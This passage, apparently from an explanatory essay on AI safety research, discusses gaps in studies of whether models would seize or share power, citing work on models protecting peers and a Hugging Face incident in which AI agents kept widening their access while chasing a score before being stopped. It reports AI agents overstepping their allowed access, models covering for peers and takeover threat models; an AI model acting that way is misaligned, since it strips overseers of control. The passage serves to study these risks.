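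None of the studies described here had models choose between ruling alone and sharing power. Payne's players could surrender or fight, but they could not choose to share rule. Song's team measured whether models would protect a peer, but a model that did so might still want to rule everyone else. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to cover this and to trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it.

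The Hugging Face records contain a few hints. The leading organiser handed out work and did not try to keep the board to itself. Agents shared their discoveries freely, even when this didn't help with their own tasks. But they also kept widening their access. A large share of them stopped running suddenly on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Nobody knows what they would have done with that access after getting the score they were trying to get.

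A convincing high-stakes test would be hard to run. The model would have to believe it could take control, so the experimenters would have to deceive it thoroughly or give it dangerous power.
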